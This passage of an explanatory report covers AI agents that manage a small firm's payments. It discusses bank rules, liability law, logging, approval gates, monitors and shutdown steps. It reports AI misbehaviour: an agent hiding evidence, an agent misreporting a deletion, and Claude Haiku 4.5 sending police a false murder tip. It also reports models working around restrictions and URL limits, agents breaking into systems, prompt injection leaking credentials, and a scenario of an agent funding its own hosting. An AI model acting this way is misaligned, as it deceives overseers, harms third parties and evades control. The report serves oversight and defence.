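| Wells Fargo | Not outright, but reserves the right | Yes, in terms effective 24 November | Customers may use agents at their own risk |
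| PNC | Yes, in terms effective 19 December | Seeks to limit its liability | Unclear |

JPMorgan announced its position first, on 13 October, when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that outside agents were too risky for clients and for the bank. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that the bank confirmed the same day that it was already blocking them. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, likewise describes a ban on agents logging in to accounts or acting on them. Agents can still read some data, such as balances, through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. They can't send money or pay bills, and the bank has set no date for allowing this, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

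Citi says publicly that it doesn't permit outside agents to log in or make transactions. But in the new section of its user agreement, it only "cautions" customers against using them and reserves the right to block them without notice. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her, even when the agent contradicts her instructions. The same applies if someone leaks or passes on the login details she gave the agent. She also has to monitor the agent.

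Wells Fargo relies mainly on shifting the risk to customers. National Law Review counts four hard blocks among JPMorgan, Schwab, Citi and Wells Fargo, but its table shows three, with Wells Fargo as the exception. According to that table, Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction by an agent as authorised. The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder and says that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

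Bank of America wants a human to approve any money leaving an account and is limiting agents' access while it works out who would be liable, according to The Paypers (2026). PNC's new agreement was not yet in force when WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts* (2026) described it in the weeks before 19 December.

Schwab may come closest to offering a delegated token. It plans to let agents fetch balances and do research through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* explains that the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only by itself. Schwab therefore has to enforce read-only access through the permissions it grants.

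Even read-only access sometimes involves sharing a password. According to Mother Jones, some users give Plaid their bank login, while others approve the connection on their bank's website. The second method is safer because the password stays with the bank. Neither method prevents an agent from accidentally disclosing the data it can read, as Grok Bot did when it posted its owner's balances to his colleagues.

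### Security and cheap deposits

The banks' security argument is sound but limited. If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank can't easily tell whether the customer, her agent or a thief is acting. Login codes don't help, because the customer hands those over too.

There is much less evidence that agents have taken money. On 22 October Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that agents were already inside customer accounts, that some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted call centres. Reuters couldn't immediately verify these reports, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Morgan Stanley, which also blocks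 outside agents, said it hadn't seen any rogue agents on its platforms.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, gave the only count of blocked attempts. He said his firm blocks unauthorised agents some 10 to 20 times a week, and that this wasn't a high number. Many of these agents were presumably trying to log in at their owners' request.

The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Checking accounts in the United States pay an average of 0.1% interest, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. Most people don't move their spare cash to accounts that pay more, but an agent could do it every night. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The Paypers reports an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their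 combined earnings.

PNC openly treats this as a matter of competition, arguing that banks have to offer better service now that technology makes deposits easier to move, according to PYMNTS's *PNC Combats AI-Enabled Deposit Flight With Better Tech and Service* (2026). JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts customers' cash flow and moves their money to earn more interest. So JPMorgan evidently accepts that at least its own software can move customers' money safely.

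The access the banks offer in place of passwords can help show whether they mainly care about security or about keeping deposits. A token that let an agent pay three named suppliers up to $300 each would remove most of the security problem. The banks would also lose few deposits, because the agent couldn't move the balance to another bank. If the banks are mainly worried about security, they have good reason to offer such tokens within a few years. So far, the outside connections they allow or plan are read-only.

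In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, adopted a rule that would have required banks to share customers' data with authorised third parties for free. A court blocked its enforcement, and the first deadline passed in April 2026 without effect. In August the agency sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the open questions include whether banks may charge fees and who counts as a customer's authorised representative, and the answers could decide whether agents can access the data at all.

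### What the law calls an unauthorised transfer

If an agent wrongly moves money out of a US consumer's account, the main federal rules are the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it. They cover accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so they don't cover the design firm's account. Suppose instead that the partner connects an agent to her personal checking account.

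Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device, which means a card, code or other means of getting into the account. This exclusion ends once the consumer has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

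For transfers that are unauthorised, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it:

| When she reports | Her maximum share |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that a card or code was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement that shows an unauthorised transfer | No upper limit for transfers made after those 60 days, if the bank proves that an earlier report would have prevented them |

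Suppose a thief steals a customer's password and takes $300 in the first two business days after she learns of the theft, then another $600 before she reports it on the fifth. If the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers, she bears $50 for the first period plus $600 for the second, capped at $500 in total. The bank bears the remaining $400. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, carelessness doesn't raise her share, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

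The Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, although a bank may agree to give more protection than the Act requires. The Act also puts the burden on the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the partner gives her agent her bank password and tells it to pay a plumber $200, and it sends him $2,000 by mistake. The bank has a strong argument that the exception applies. Under the commentary, a consumer who gives an access device to a family member or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until she notifies the bank. An agent that sends ten times the right amount looks very similar. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* takes this view and says a customer would be highly unlikely to get her money back.

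She could reply that the exception covers a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither. But this argument can easily undermine her claim, because a transfer counts as unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is just a tool, she initiated the transfer herself, much as if she had typed an extra zero. If she uses a hosted agent such as Muse, a court might instead treat the company that runs it as the person who received the password, and the exception would then apply.

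Her claim is stronger if she never gave the agent the means to make the payment. Suppose she approved a read-only connection, and the agent found her password in an old e-mail and used it to send the $2,000. The agent had no actual authority to pay anyone, and she hadn't knowingly given it the password. The bank could still argue that she left the password where the agent could find it, but carelessness isn't a ground for making her pay more. A limited token therefore makes such a transfer less likely and improves her claim if one happens anyway.

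Prompt injection is the hardest case. Suppose a forger's message tricks a customer's agent into sending him $2,000 using the password she gave it. The bank will say that the agent initiated the transfer, and the customer will say that the forger did, through the agent. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud, but this forger never had the password and only misled the agent that did. Both readings fit the text, which was written long before anyone could mislead a program this way.

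Parts of Citi's new terms seem to go further than the law allows. If a thief breaks into the agent company's servers, steals the partner's password and empties her account, she didn't furnish the password to him. That looks like an ordinary unauthorised transfer under Regulation E, but Citi says it will treat the transfer as authorised by her. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent had authority, while Regulation E requires banks to investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer in time. Citi makes an exception for applicable law in the sentence about agents that exceed their authority, but not in the sentence about leaked passwords. A court would probably apply the law in both cases, but a customer who reads only the agreement may never make a claim.

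Hill (2026) reports that lawyers expect these questions to end in litigation. Banks recognized the problem early. Their lobby group, the Consumer Bankers Association, published *Agentic AI Payments* after a meeting on the subject in autumn 2025, and the paper has a chapter on the gaps in existing law.

A customer who wants to stop an agent should tell the bank as well as the agent's company, because only notice to the bank ends the exception. She should also change her password. National Law Review advises banks to have staff ready to take these calls, ask for the agent's name and issue new credentials on request.

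The company behind the agent may pay part of a loss voluntarily. Meta offers Muse users free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for purchases that go wrong, according to Cybernews. Even if that cover extended to bank transfers, $1,000 would replace only 2.5% of a $40,000 account. Whether the customer could sue the company for the rest depends mainly on contract and negligence law.

### Business accounts and card disputes

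The design firm has much weaker protection for its bank account. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have adopted, covers wires and similar transfers by businesses. If the bank and the firm agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the bank can generally hold the firm to a payment that nobody authorised. The firm can avoid the loss if it proves that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got access through a source it controlled. That will be nearly impossible if the firm's own agent sent the order using the firm's password.

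Citi's contract makes businesses responsible for unauthorised access with their credentials, whether by employees or third parties. Wells Fargo's terms from May 2025, since replaced, bound customers to any wire that passed the bank's checks and gave them 14 days to report a problem. They also allowed the bank to pay by account number even if the number didn't match the recipient's name. If a forger sent the agent new account details for the paper supplier, the transfer would have the supplier's name on it, but the money would go to the forger.

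A bank's terms can also cancel a safeguard the firm thinks it has. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026), customers agree that any rule requiring two signatures doesn't apply to electronic transfers. A firm with such a rule for its cheques would have an authority cut of 2 on paper but 1 online, so an agent with one login could pay alone. The partner should ask her bank for an approval step that covers online transfers, and test it with a small payment.

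Federal law treats credit cards differently, limiting the holder's share of unauthorised use to $50, even on business cards. An issuer can agree on other terms with an organisation that has at least ten employee cards, but a firm of six probably has fewer. However, use counts as unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Because the partner gave the agent the card to pay bills, the $50 limit is unlikely to help when the agent pays the wrong one. Business debit and prepaid cards generally lack even this protection, so any protection depends on the rules of the card network and the issuer.

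Card networks let customers dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, whoever made the payment. To dispute the forged $240 bill, the partner should therefore tell the card issuer that the firm never received any paper samples, which is true and easy to support, instead of trying to show that her agent had no authority to buy them.

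## Watching, approving and shutting down

The partner can dispute the forged $240 charge only if she notices it. The invoice agent's loop starts up to 108 times a day, mostly while nobody is watching, so she needs a reliable record of what it did. She also needs a chance to stop its riskiest actions before it takes them, and a way to shut off both its accounts and its container.

### What to record

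To find out why the agent paid a forged bill, the firm has to know what text the model received, what it requested and what happened outside. A usable record of the payment might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | E-mail 4417, 2:10 a.m. | What started the run, and whose rights applied |
| Model | Name and exact version | Whether the provider had changed the model |
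| Prompt | Full text | What led to the request |
| Memory version | Git version 7c1e | Which notes the agent had at that moment |
| Tool call | Payee, amount, invoice number | What exactly the model asked for |
| Approval | None needed, under $300 | Whether a person saw it first |
| Credential | Card key of copy 1 | Which copy of the agent acted |
| Result | Issuer's reference number | Whether the payment went through |

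The memory version is the easiest of these to forget. If an attacker plants false payment details in an agent's memory file, the agent may rewrite the file afterwards, so the details may appear only in the version from the day of the payment.

The firm can also rerun the same model on the exact prompt to see whether it produces the same request. The model's output is partly random, so this takes perhaps twenty runs. Asking the agent why it paid is much less useful, because the model will generate a new explanation from its current prompt.

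Storing the log is cheap. If every run takes six model calls, as the one for the paper samples did, the agent makes 648 calls a day. The seed files add about 24 kilobytes to each call, or 15.6 MB a day and less than half a gigabyte a month. The firm can avoid most of that by storing each version of the files once. Privacy is a bigger problem, since the log will contain clients' e-mails and possibly passwords. The logging software should remove known secrets before it writes a record, and the firm should limit who can read the log and decide when to delete old entries.

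### Where to keep the log and what to compare it with

An agent's log has to be stored outside its container, because an agent that can run commands in the container can edit any log kept there, and so can an intruder. One agent in the AI Security Institute's tests tried to hide evidence of what it had done.

The firm's `gatekeeper` proxy is a good place to collect the records, because every model call, e-mail and payment request passes through it. But the proxy has an internet connection, so an attacker may take it over too. It should send each record at once to another machine that accepts new entries and offers no way to change old ones. That machine can link the entries by calculating

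hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ + recordₙ),

where hₙ is the fingerprint of entry n. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The partner can detect this if she receives the latest fingerprint on her phone each evening. The fingerprints don't show that an entry was true in the first place. The proxy also can't observe file edits and commands inside the container, so the firm has to take those from the harness and check them against snapshots of the volume.

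Even an accurate log of requests doesn't show what happened afterwards. The agent Ash, for example, reported that it had deleted an e-mail that was still on Proton's server. The firm has to compare the agent's reports and the log with the outside services' records, such as the card statement and the mail provider's list of sent messages.

| What doesn't match | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent reports a payment, but the log has no request | The agent made up the payment or never got round to it |
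| The log has a request, but the issuer has no payment | The issuer declined it, or the connection failed |
| The issuer has a payment, but the log has no request | Someone else has the card number, or another copy of the agent is running |
| The log has fewer than 48 heartbeats for a day | The agent stalled or crashed |

An ordinary script can make these comparisons every morning by matching amounts and reference numbers. The script doesn't need a language model, so instructions in an e-mail can't stop it from reporting a difference.

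### Which actions to hold for approval

A log helps only after an action has happened, but the harness can prevent a bad action by holding the model's request until a person approves it. The obvious actions to hold are outgoing messages, payments, new accounts and changes to permissions, since these either affect other people or increase what the agent can do next. Reading, filing and drafting can usually go ahead without approval.

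Suppose the invoice agent takes 40 outward actions a day, and the partner needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 80 minutes a day, or 40 hours in a 30-day month, which reduces the time the agent saves her. If the harness holds only the five riskiest actions for her approval, she spends ten minutes a day, but the other 35 go out without anyone reading them.

To choose the five, she can compare the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. A check is worthwhile if

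p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that she notices, L is the loss if she doesn't, and c is the cost of her time. Assume that p is 1%, d is 80%, and two minutes of her time cost $2. Checking a $240 payment then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $240 = $1.92, slightly less than it costs. Checking an e-mail that offers 25% off a $10,000 job prevents $20. A reply about the status of a bill, which might cost $5 to put right, comes to 4 cents.

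The percentages are guesses, but the order is useful. Most owners would hold payments first, although the card already limits those and nothing limits the e-mails. A payment to a new payee is more likely to be wrong, so it is worth checking even if it is small. New accounts and permission changes don't fit the formula well, because they increase the possible damage from everything the agent does later. They should also be rare enough for the partner to check them all.

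The approval screen should show the exact recipient, amount and text from the tool call instead of the agent's summary, because an e-mail that misled the agent can also distort the summary. The approval should apply only to that call, so that a changed account number requires a new approval. A forged bill may look as normal to the partner as it did to the agent, so the screen should also show the matching order or show that there isn't one.

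### How approval habits change

People supervise an agent differently once they are used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

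Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise the agent, from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the figures whether experienced users had good reasons to trust the agent or had just grown tired of approving steps. People who distrusted it may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

Interrupting works less well for an agent that handles invoices. The partner can't take back an e-mail the way a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, and she is asleep during many of the heartbeats. In the same study's data on agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, appeared irreversible. Most of the invoice agent's 40 outward actions are irreversible. So if the partner first learns to trust an agent on coding work, she may become too relaxed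 about the invoice agent.

To measure her attention, the harness could put a bill she has marked as fake in the queue once a week and record whether she rejects it, without running the payment. If she approves half of the fakes, d is 50% instead of the assumed 80%, and she probably has too many requests to check. Careful attention won't help if someone has deceived her. InfoQ (2026) describes an exercise in which an employee fell for a phishing message and gave Claude Code the attacker's instruction. Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts.

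### Software that reviews the agent

A second model can check every request in seconds, at any hour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a system, which Anthropic uses in its own tests. A classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Blocking should come first because an alert after the call would be too late to stop an e-mail.

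Suppose such a reviewer catches 90% of the invoice agent's bad actions and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. If 1% of the agent's 40 daily outward actions are bad, the reviewer flags about 1.2 actions a day, and roughly two thirds of those are false alarms. The partner would spend less than three minutes a day checking the flagged actions. The agent would take about 12 bad actions a month, and the reviewer would miss about one of them. If that one is the $2,500 discount, the loss would outweigh the time saved, so she should still approve the most expensive kinds of action herself.

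The 90% figure is also optimistic when someone is attacking the agent. An e-mail that deceives the agent may also deceive a reviewer that reads the same text. The audit tool AgentDoG missed most of the memory attacks on OpenClaw. A reviewer built to detect escapes may also miss other kinds of harm.

Automated reviews of old logs can fail in a different way, by leaving out relevant logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A model had helped choose what to search, and the selection left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, and in it they found a fourth break-in, from January.

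Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. So the company had a record of the January break-in for about seven months before anyone recognised the break-in, and it had already searched for such cases once.

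### The false homicide tip

When Anthropic extended the search to less serious behaviour, it found that one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false murder tip to the police. The Indian Express calls this the first known case of its kind. The model was taking part in an automated test in which it visited randomly selected web pages, thought up an example task for each and carried it out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, it was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings.

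The model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information, that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, and that the police should get in touch. The page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank, so the police couldn't have replied.

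The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that officials didn't explain why the filter caught it, but said that a person has to vet every tip before anyone follows it up. The police found no sign of a breach of their systems.

Anthropic had a record of the tip from the start, but no one knew to look for it. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says in a letter to the company that Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, five days after the tip. It began with cybersecurity tests and reached this test on 28 September, 72 days after the tip. According to the police, Anthropic notified them on 7 October and met them the next day. A note in Anthropic's report dates the notification to 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete".

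Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They also objected that an AI system had presented made-up information as if it came from someone who knew about a killing, in a case with real victims and grieving families.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, says the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) replies that the harm was small because a police spam filter caught the tip, after nothing on Anthropic's side had. This criticism is fair, since Anthropic can take credit for finding and publishing the case but not for limiting the harm.

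Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, although the company says its view may change. The blank contact fields fit that explanation. But the form had no field for marking a submission as an example, so the police received what appeared to be a witness statement.

Anthropic attributes most of the other cases in the report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. For example, one unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. Persistence doesn't explain the police tip well, because nothing had blocked the model in that case.

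Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, so the department processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Reports disagree about the dates. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places them all in 2026. PJ Media's dates are more likely to be right because they come from an official. If so, 19 of the 20 applications went unreported for about 14 months.

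Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches Claude getting around restrictions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company also dropped some public tests, moved others offline, restricted the tools Claude uses to fetch web pages, and is fixing or removing training tasks that encourage the behaviour. Anthropic tested new software for detecting and blocking the behaviour on the reported cases, and it stopped all of them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company already knew about those cases.

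The report announces no change to web access in Anthropic's products, so an owner whose agent uses Claude shouldn't assume that these protections apply to it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials have since said AI companies must notify the parties their models affect. PJ Media notes that the government's statement didn't specify a penalty for failing to do so.

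### What a list of forbidden actions leaves out

The tip broke almost none of the model's rules. It involved no login, account, purchase or personal data, and whether a false witness statement is "destructive" depends on how one reads the word. The list was evidently written with shops and user accounts in mind, but the randomly selected pages included a police form.

Any list of forbidden actions allows the actions nobody thought of, while with a list of permitted actions the harness blocks them. Omissions from a list of permitted actions are also easier to notice, because the agent can't do part of its job and the owner soon hears about it. If she leaves something off a list of forbidden actions, she may find out only after the agent has done something harmful or illegal.

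Software must also be able to enforce the instruction. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Browsers normally fetch a page with a GET request and submit a form with a POST request, so a proxy can let GET requests through and hold every POST request until someone approves it, without having to identify the final click. This would almost certainly have stopped the tip.

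This rule has gaps. Some websites use POST for ordinary searches, and some accept an order or cancel a subscription when a browser just opens a link. An agent can also send data out by putting it in the address of a page it fetches. Anthropic limits the length of addresses in some of its fetch tools partly for this reason, but several Claude models got around the limit by using services that shorten web addresses.

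A rule against discounts in the invoice agent's AGENTS.md doesn't forbid the agent from promising early delivery, accepting a client's contract terms or admitting fault. A rule that it "may write to clients" is no better, since it permits all of these. The partner could instead permit a few standard messages, such as confirming receipt of a bill or asking for a missing order number, and have the harness hold everything else for her approval. The agent's replies would be stiffer, but she could keep the number of approvals low and still read the riskiest messages.

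### Shutting an agent down

Suppose the partner discovers on a Friday evening that the agent has been sending client data to a stranger. Her first thought may be to stop the container. This ends the model's loop, but it leaves the card, the mailbox and the phone number active, and anyone who has copied a credential can keep using it. It also erases the scratch folder `/tmp`, which may contain evidence. A better order is:

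1. Revoke the tokens and keys at each service, and remove them from the proxy. Deleting them only from the proxy would leave any stolen copies working. She should check the services' activity records again once any old access tokens have expired.
2. Freeze the card through the issuer. This also stops a thief who has only the card number, and any subscription the agent has taken out.
3. Suspend the mailbox and the phone number without giving them up, since login codes may still arrive there. The agent should no longer be able to read, send or call, but new messages should go to the partner.
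4. Cancel scheduled jobs. Some are in the harness or the platform's scheduler, and others are at outside services, such as an e-mail queued for Monday or a payment dated next week.
5. Save the evidence. The command `docker pause invoice-agent` freezes the container's programs, so that they can't change files while an administrator copies the volume and `/tmp`. The log should already be safe on its own machine.
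6. Stop the container and turn off anything that would restart it, since many hosting platforms automatically replace a container that disappears.
7. Warn the people the agent dealt with. The message should come from the partner's own account, give the dates in question and say which instructions to ignore.
8. Check for copies in backups, test systems and other harnesses that may have imported the agent's files. After step 6, nothing should be using its credentials, so a refused login the next day means that a copy or a thief still has one.

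If she can pause the container within seconds, she may want to do that before going through the list. Sending the agent a message to stop is no substitute, because the message may arrive too late or the model may not follow it.

The partner may also be on a plane when this happens. Any of her five colleagues should be able to start the procedure, but restarting the agent should require two people. In authority-cut terms, κ is 1 for stopping and 2 for restarting. A colleague who stops the agent without good reason delays some bills by a day, which does far less harm than an hour spent looking for someone with the right password.

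After the shutdown, the firm still has to restore a clean memory from its version history, and it should do that before it issues new credentials.

### Agents that pay for their own hosting

Most forgotten software stops when the payment card on the account expires. An agent that can pay for its own server doesn't have this limit. Suppose the invoice agent had $1,000 in a stablecoin wallet and spent $20 a month on its server and $26 a month on model calls for its heartbeats, as estimated earlier for the seed files. It could run for more than 21 months after the firm forgot about it, or indefinitely if it earned $46 a month.

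The agent still depends on others. The hosting company can switch off the server, the model provider can refuse its calls, and anyone else with the wallet's key can empty it. But each of them first has to know there is a problem, and the host may know its customer only by a wallet address. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own server doesn't need a model provider, though it would have to pay for much more powerful hardware.

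The card's limits don't prevent this, because a $20 server is well below $300. The partner should pay for hosting from an account that the agent can't use and, if her issuer allows it, block the card at hosting companies. A platform can also make each agent stop after 30 days unless its owner logs in and renews it. This would occasionally interrupt an agent that someone still needs, but it would stop agents whose owners have left the firm.

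But an agent can also get a server without paying for it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran code on dozens of the company's machines.

### What platforms disclose about monitoring and stopping

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 well-known agent products, using public documents and the companies' replies to questions. For 12 of them, it found either no way for users to monitor usage or only a notice when they reached a limit. Four products that act on their own had no documented way to stop a running agent, and some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once. For 25 of the 30 products, the companies disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

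A product may have a stop button that its documentation doesn't mention. The survey covers 2025, before OpenClaw became popular and Meta launched Muse, so it offers the design firm little information about either. Still, it suggests that an owner shouldn't assume an agent has these functions.

The partner can test a platform before she connects a real account. She could set up an invented supplier and a prepaid card with $20 on it, have the agent pay ten bills of $1 each, and press stop after the second. The card statement will show how many more payments went through, and she can check whether the platform's log lists the same payments.

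## Legal responsibility for what the agent says and does

A client who loses money because of the invoice agent can't sue it. An AI agent isn't a legal person in the United States or the European Union, so it can't own anything, owe anything or appear in court. The client has to claim against the owner, the platform, the model provider or an attacker, and each of them controls something different:

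| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Owner | The agent's accounts and permissions, its seed files, and which actions wait for approval |
| Platform | The harness, its default settings, and the warnings and logs the owner gets |
| Model provider | The model's training, its resistance to hostile instructions, and changes of version |
| Attacker | The text he sends, and what he does with the result |

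### Deals that no person reviewed

Suppose a client e-mails at 2 a.m. to ask for 25% off a $10,000 job. The agent agrees and the client accepts. The firm may well owe her the $2,500 discount, even though no employee was awake to approve it.

The main state law on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review. Under section 14, which the Maine Legislature publishes as *Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. That covers an order from the invoice agent to the paper supplier's software. A second rule, in FindLaw's copy of the California version, covers a program that deals with a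 person, like the client who wrote at 2 a.m.

Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because a program helped to form it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

Both laws only remove the objection that no human looked at the deal; they don't make every message from an agent binding. The client still has to show that there was an offer and an acceptance, and that the agent's e-mail counts as the firm's. The Arizona Legislature's *Automated transaction contracts* adds that ordinary contract law determines the terms.

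### When the agent gets the price wrong

UETA's rule on errors mostly protects the person dealing with a firm's agent. A client who mistakenly orders 100 boxes of business cards instead of 10 can cancel if the automated order form gave her no chance to correct the number. She must tell the firm promptly and return the cards unused. The firm has no matching right when its own agent makes the error.

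The firm has to rely on the general law of mistake, which sets strict requirements when only one party was mistaken. It would have to show that it was wrong about a basic assumption of the deal, that this made the deal materially worse for it, and that it hadn't taken on the risk. It would also have to show either that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable, or that the client caused the mistake or had reason to know about it.

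A 25% discount probably fails this test, because such discounts are common. If the agent had offered the $10,000 job for $500, the client should have suspected an error. Even then, she could argue that the firm took on the risk by letting a program it knew to be fallible negotiate prices.

A client who causes an agent's mistake is in a much weaker position. In December 2023, a visitor told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in California to agree with everything and call each answer legally binding, and it agreed to sell him a new SUV for $1. The dealer didn't sell him the car, and he could hardly have claimed in court that he thought the deal was real.

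When two programs make a deal, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate because of a fault on the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades. The majority held that it had no right to do so, and looked at what the programmer knew or believed when he wrote the software. That test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but a language model has no line of code that contains the discount. A court would have to look instead at what the owner wrote in the seed files and what she knew about the agent's habits.

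A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting proposes a simpler test. If the owner of an automated system couldn't reasonably have expected one of its actions, and the other side knew or should have known this, the other side can't rely on that action. This test would help the firm with the $500 job but not with the 25% discount. The model law has legal force only where a country adopts it.

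### Where the comparison with a human agent fails

Lawyers also use the word "agent" for a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. A sales clerk can bind a shop if she does what the shop told her she could do (actual authority), or what customers reasonably believe she may do because of how the shop has presented her (apparent authority).

Apparent authority fits the invoice agent fairly well. The firm gave it a company address and let it discuss bills, so a client may reasonably believe that it can grant a small discount, even if the firm prohibited discounts in AGENTS.md, which the client can't see. She wouldn't reasonably believe that it could give up the office lease.

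But in the United States, the influential *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) says that a program can't be an agent in this sense and is only an instrument of whoever uses it. If a court takes that literally, the firm itself sent every e-mail, including the one about the lease, and must rely on the law of mistake to avoid being bound by it. The result may often be the same, but the firm would have to show why it shouldn't be bound, whereas under agency law the client would have to show that her belief was reasonable.

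A human agent also has duties and money of her own. If she exceeds her authority, the customer can sometimes sue her, and her firm can dismiss her. Neither remedy exists against a program, so the firm or the customer bears the loss.

The partner can settle much of this in advance by having the harness add a line to every e-mail: "This AI agent can't agree to prices or contract terms." A client who has read it will find it hard to claim she relied on the agent's authority. The line stops protecting the firm if the firm regularly honours the agent's discounts anyway.

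### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and later rulings

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to treat its chatbot as responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died, and the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after the trip.

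Air Canada refused the refund and, in the tribunal's words, suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was false, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal didn't accept that he should have checked one part of the website against another. It awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

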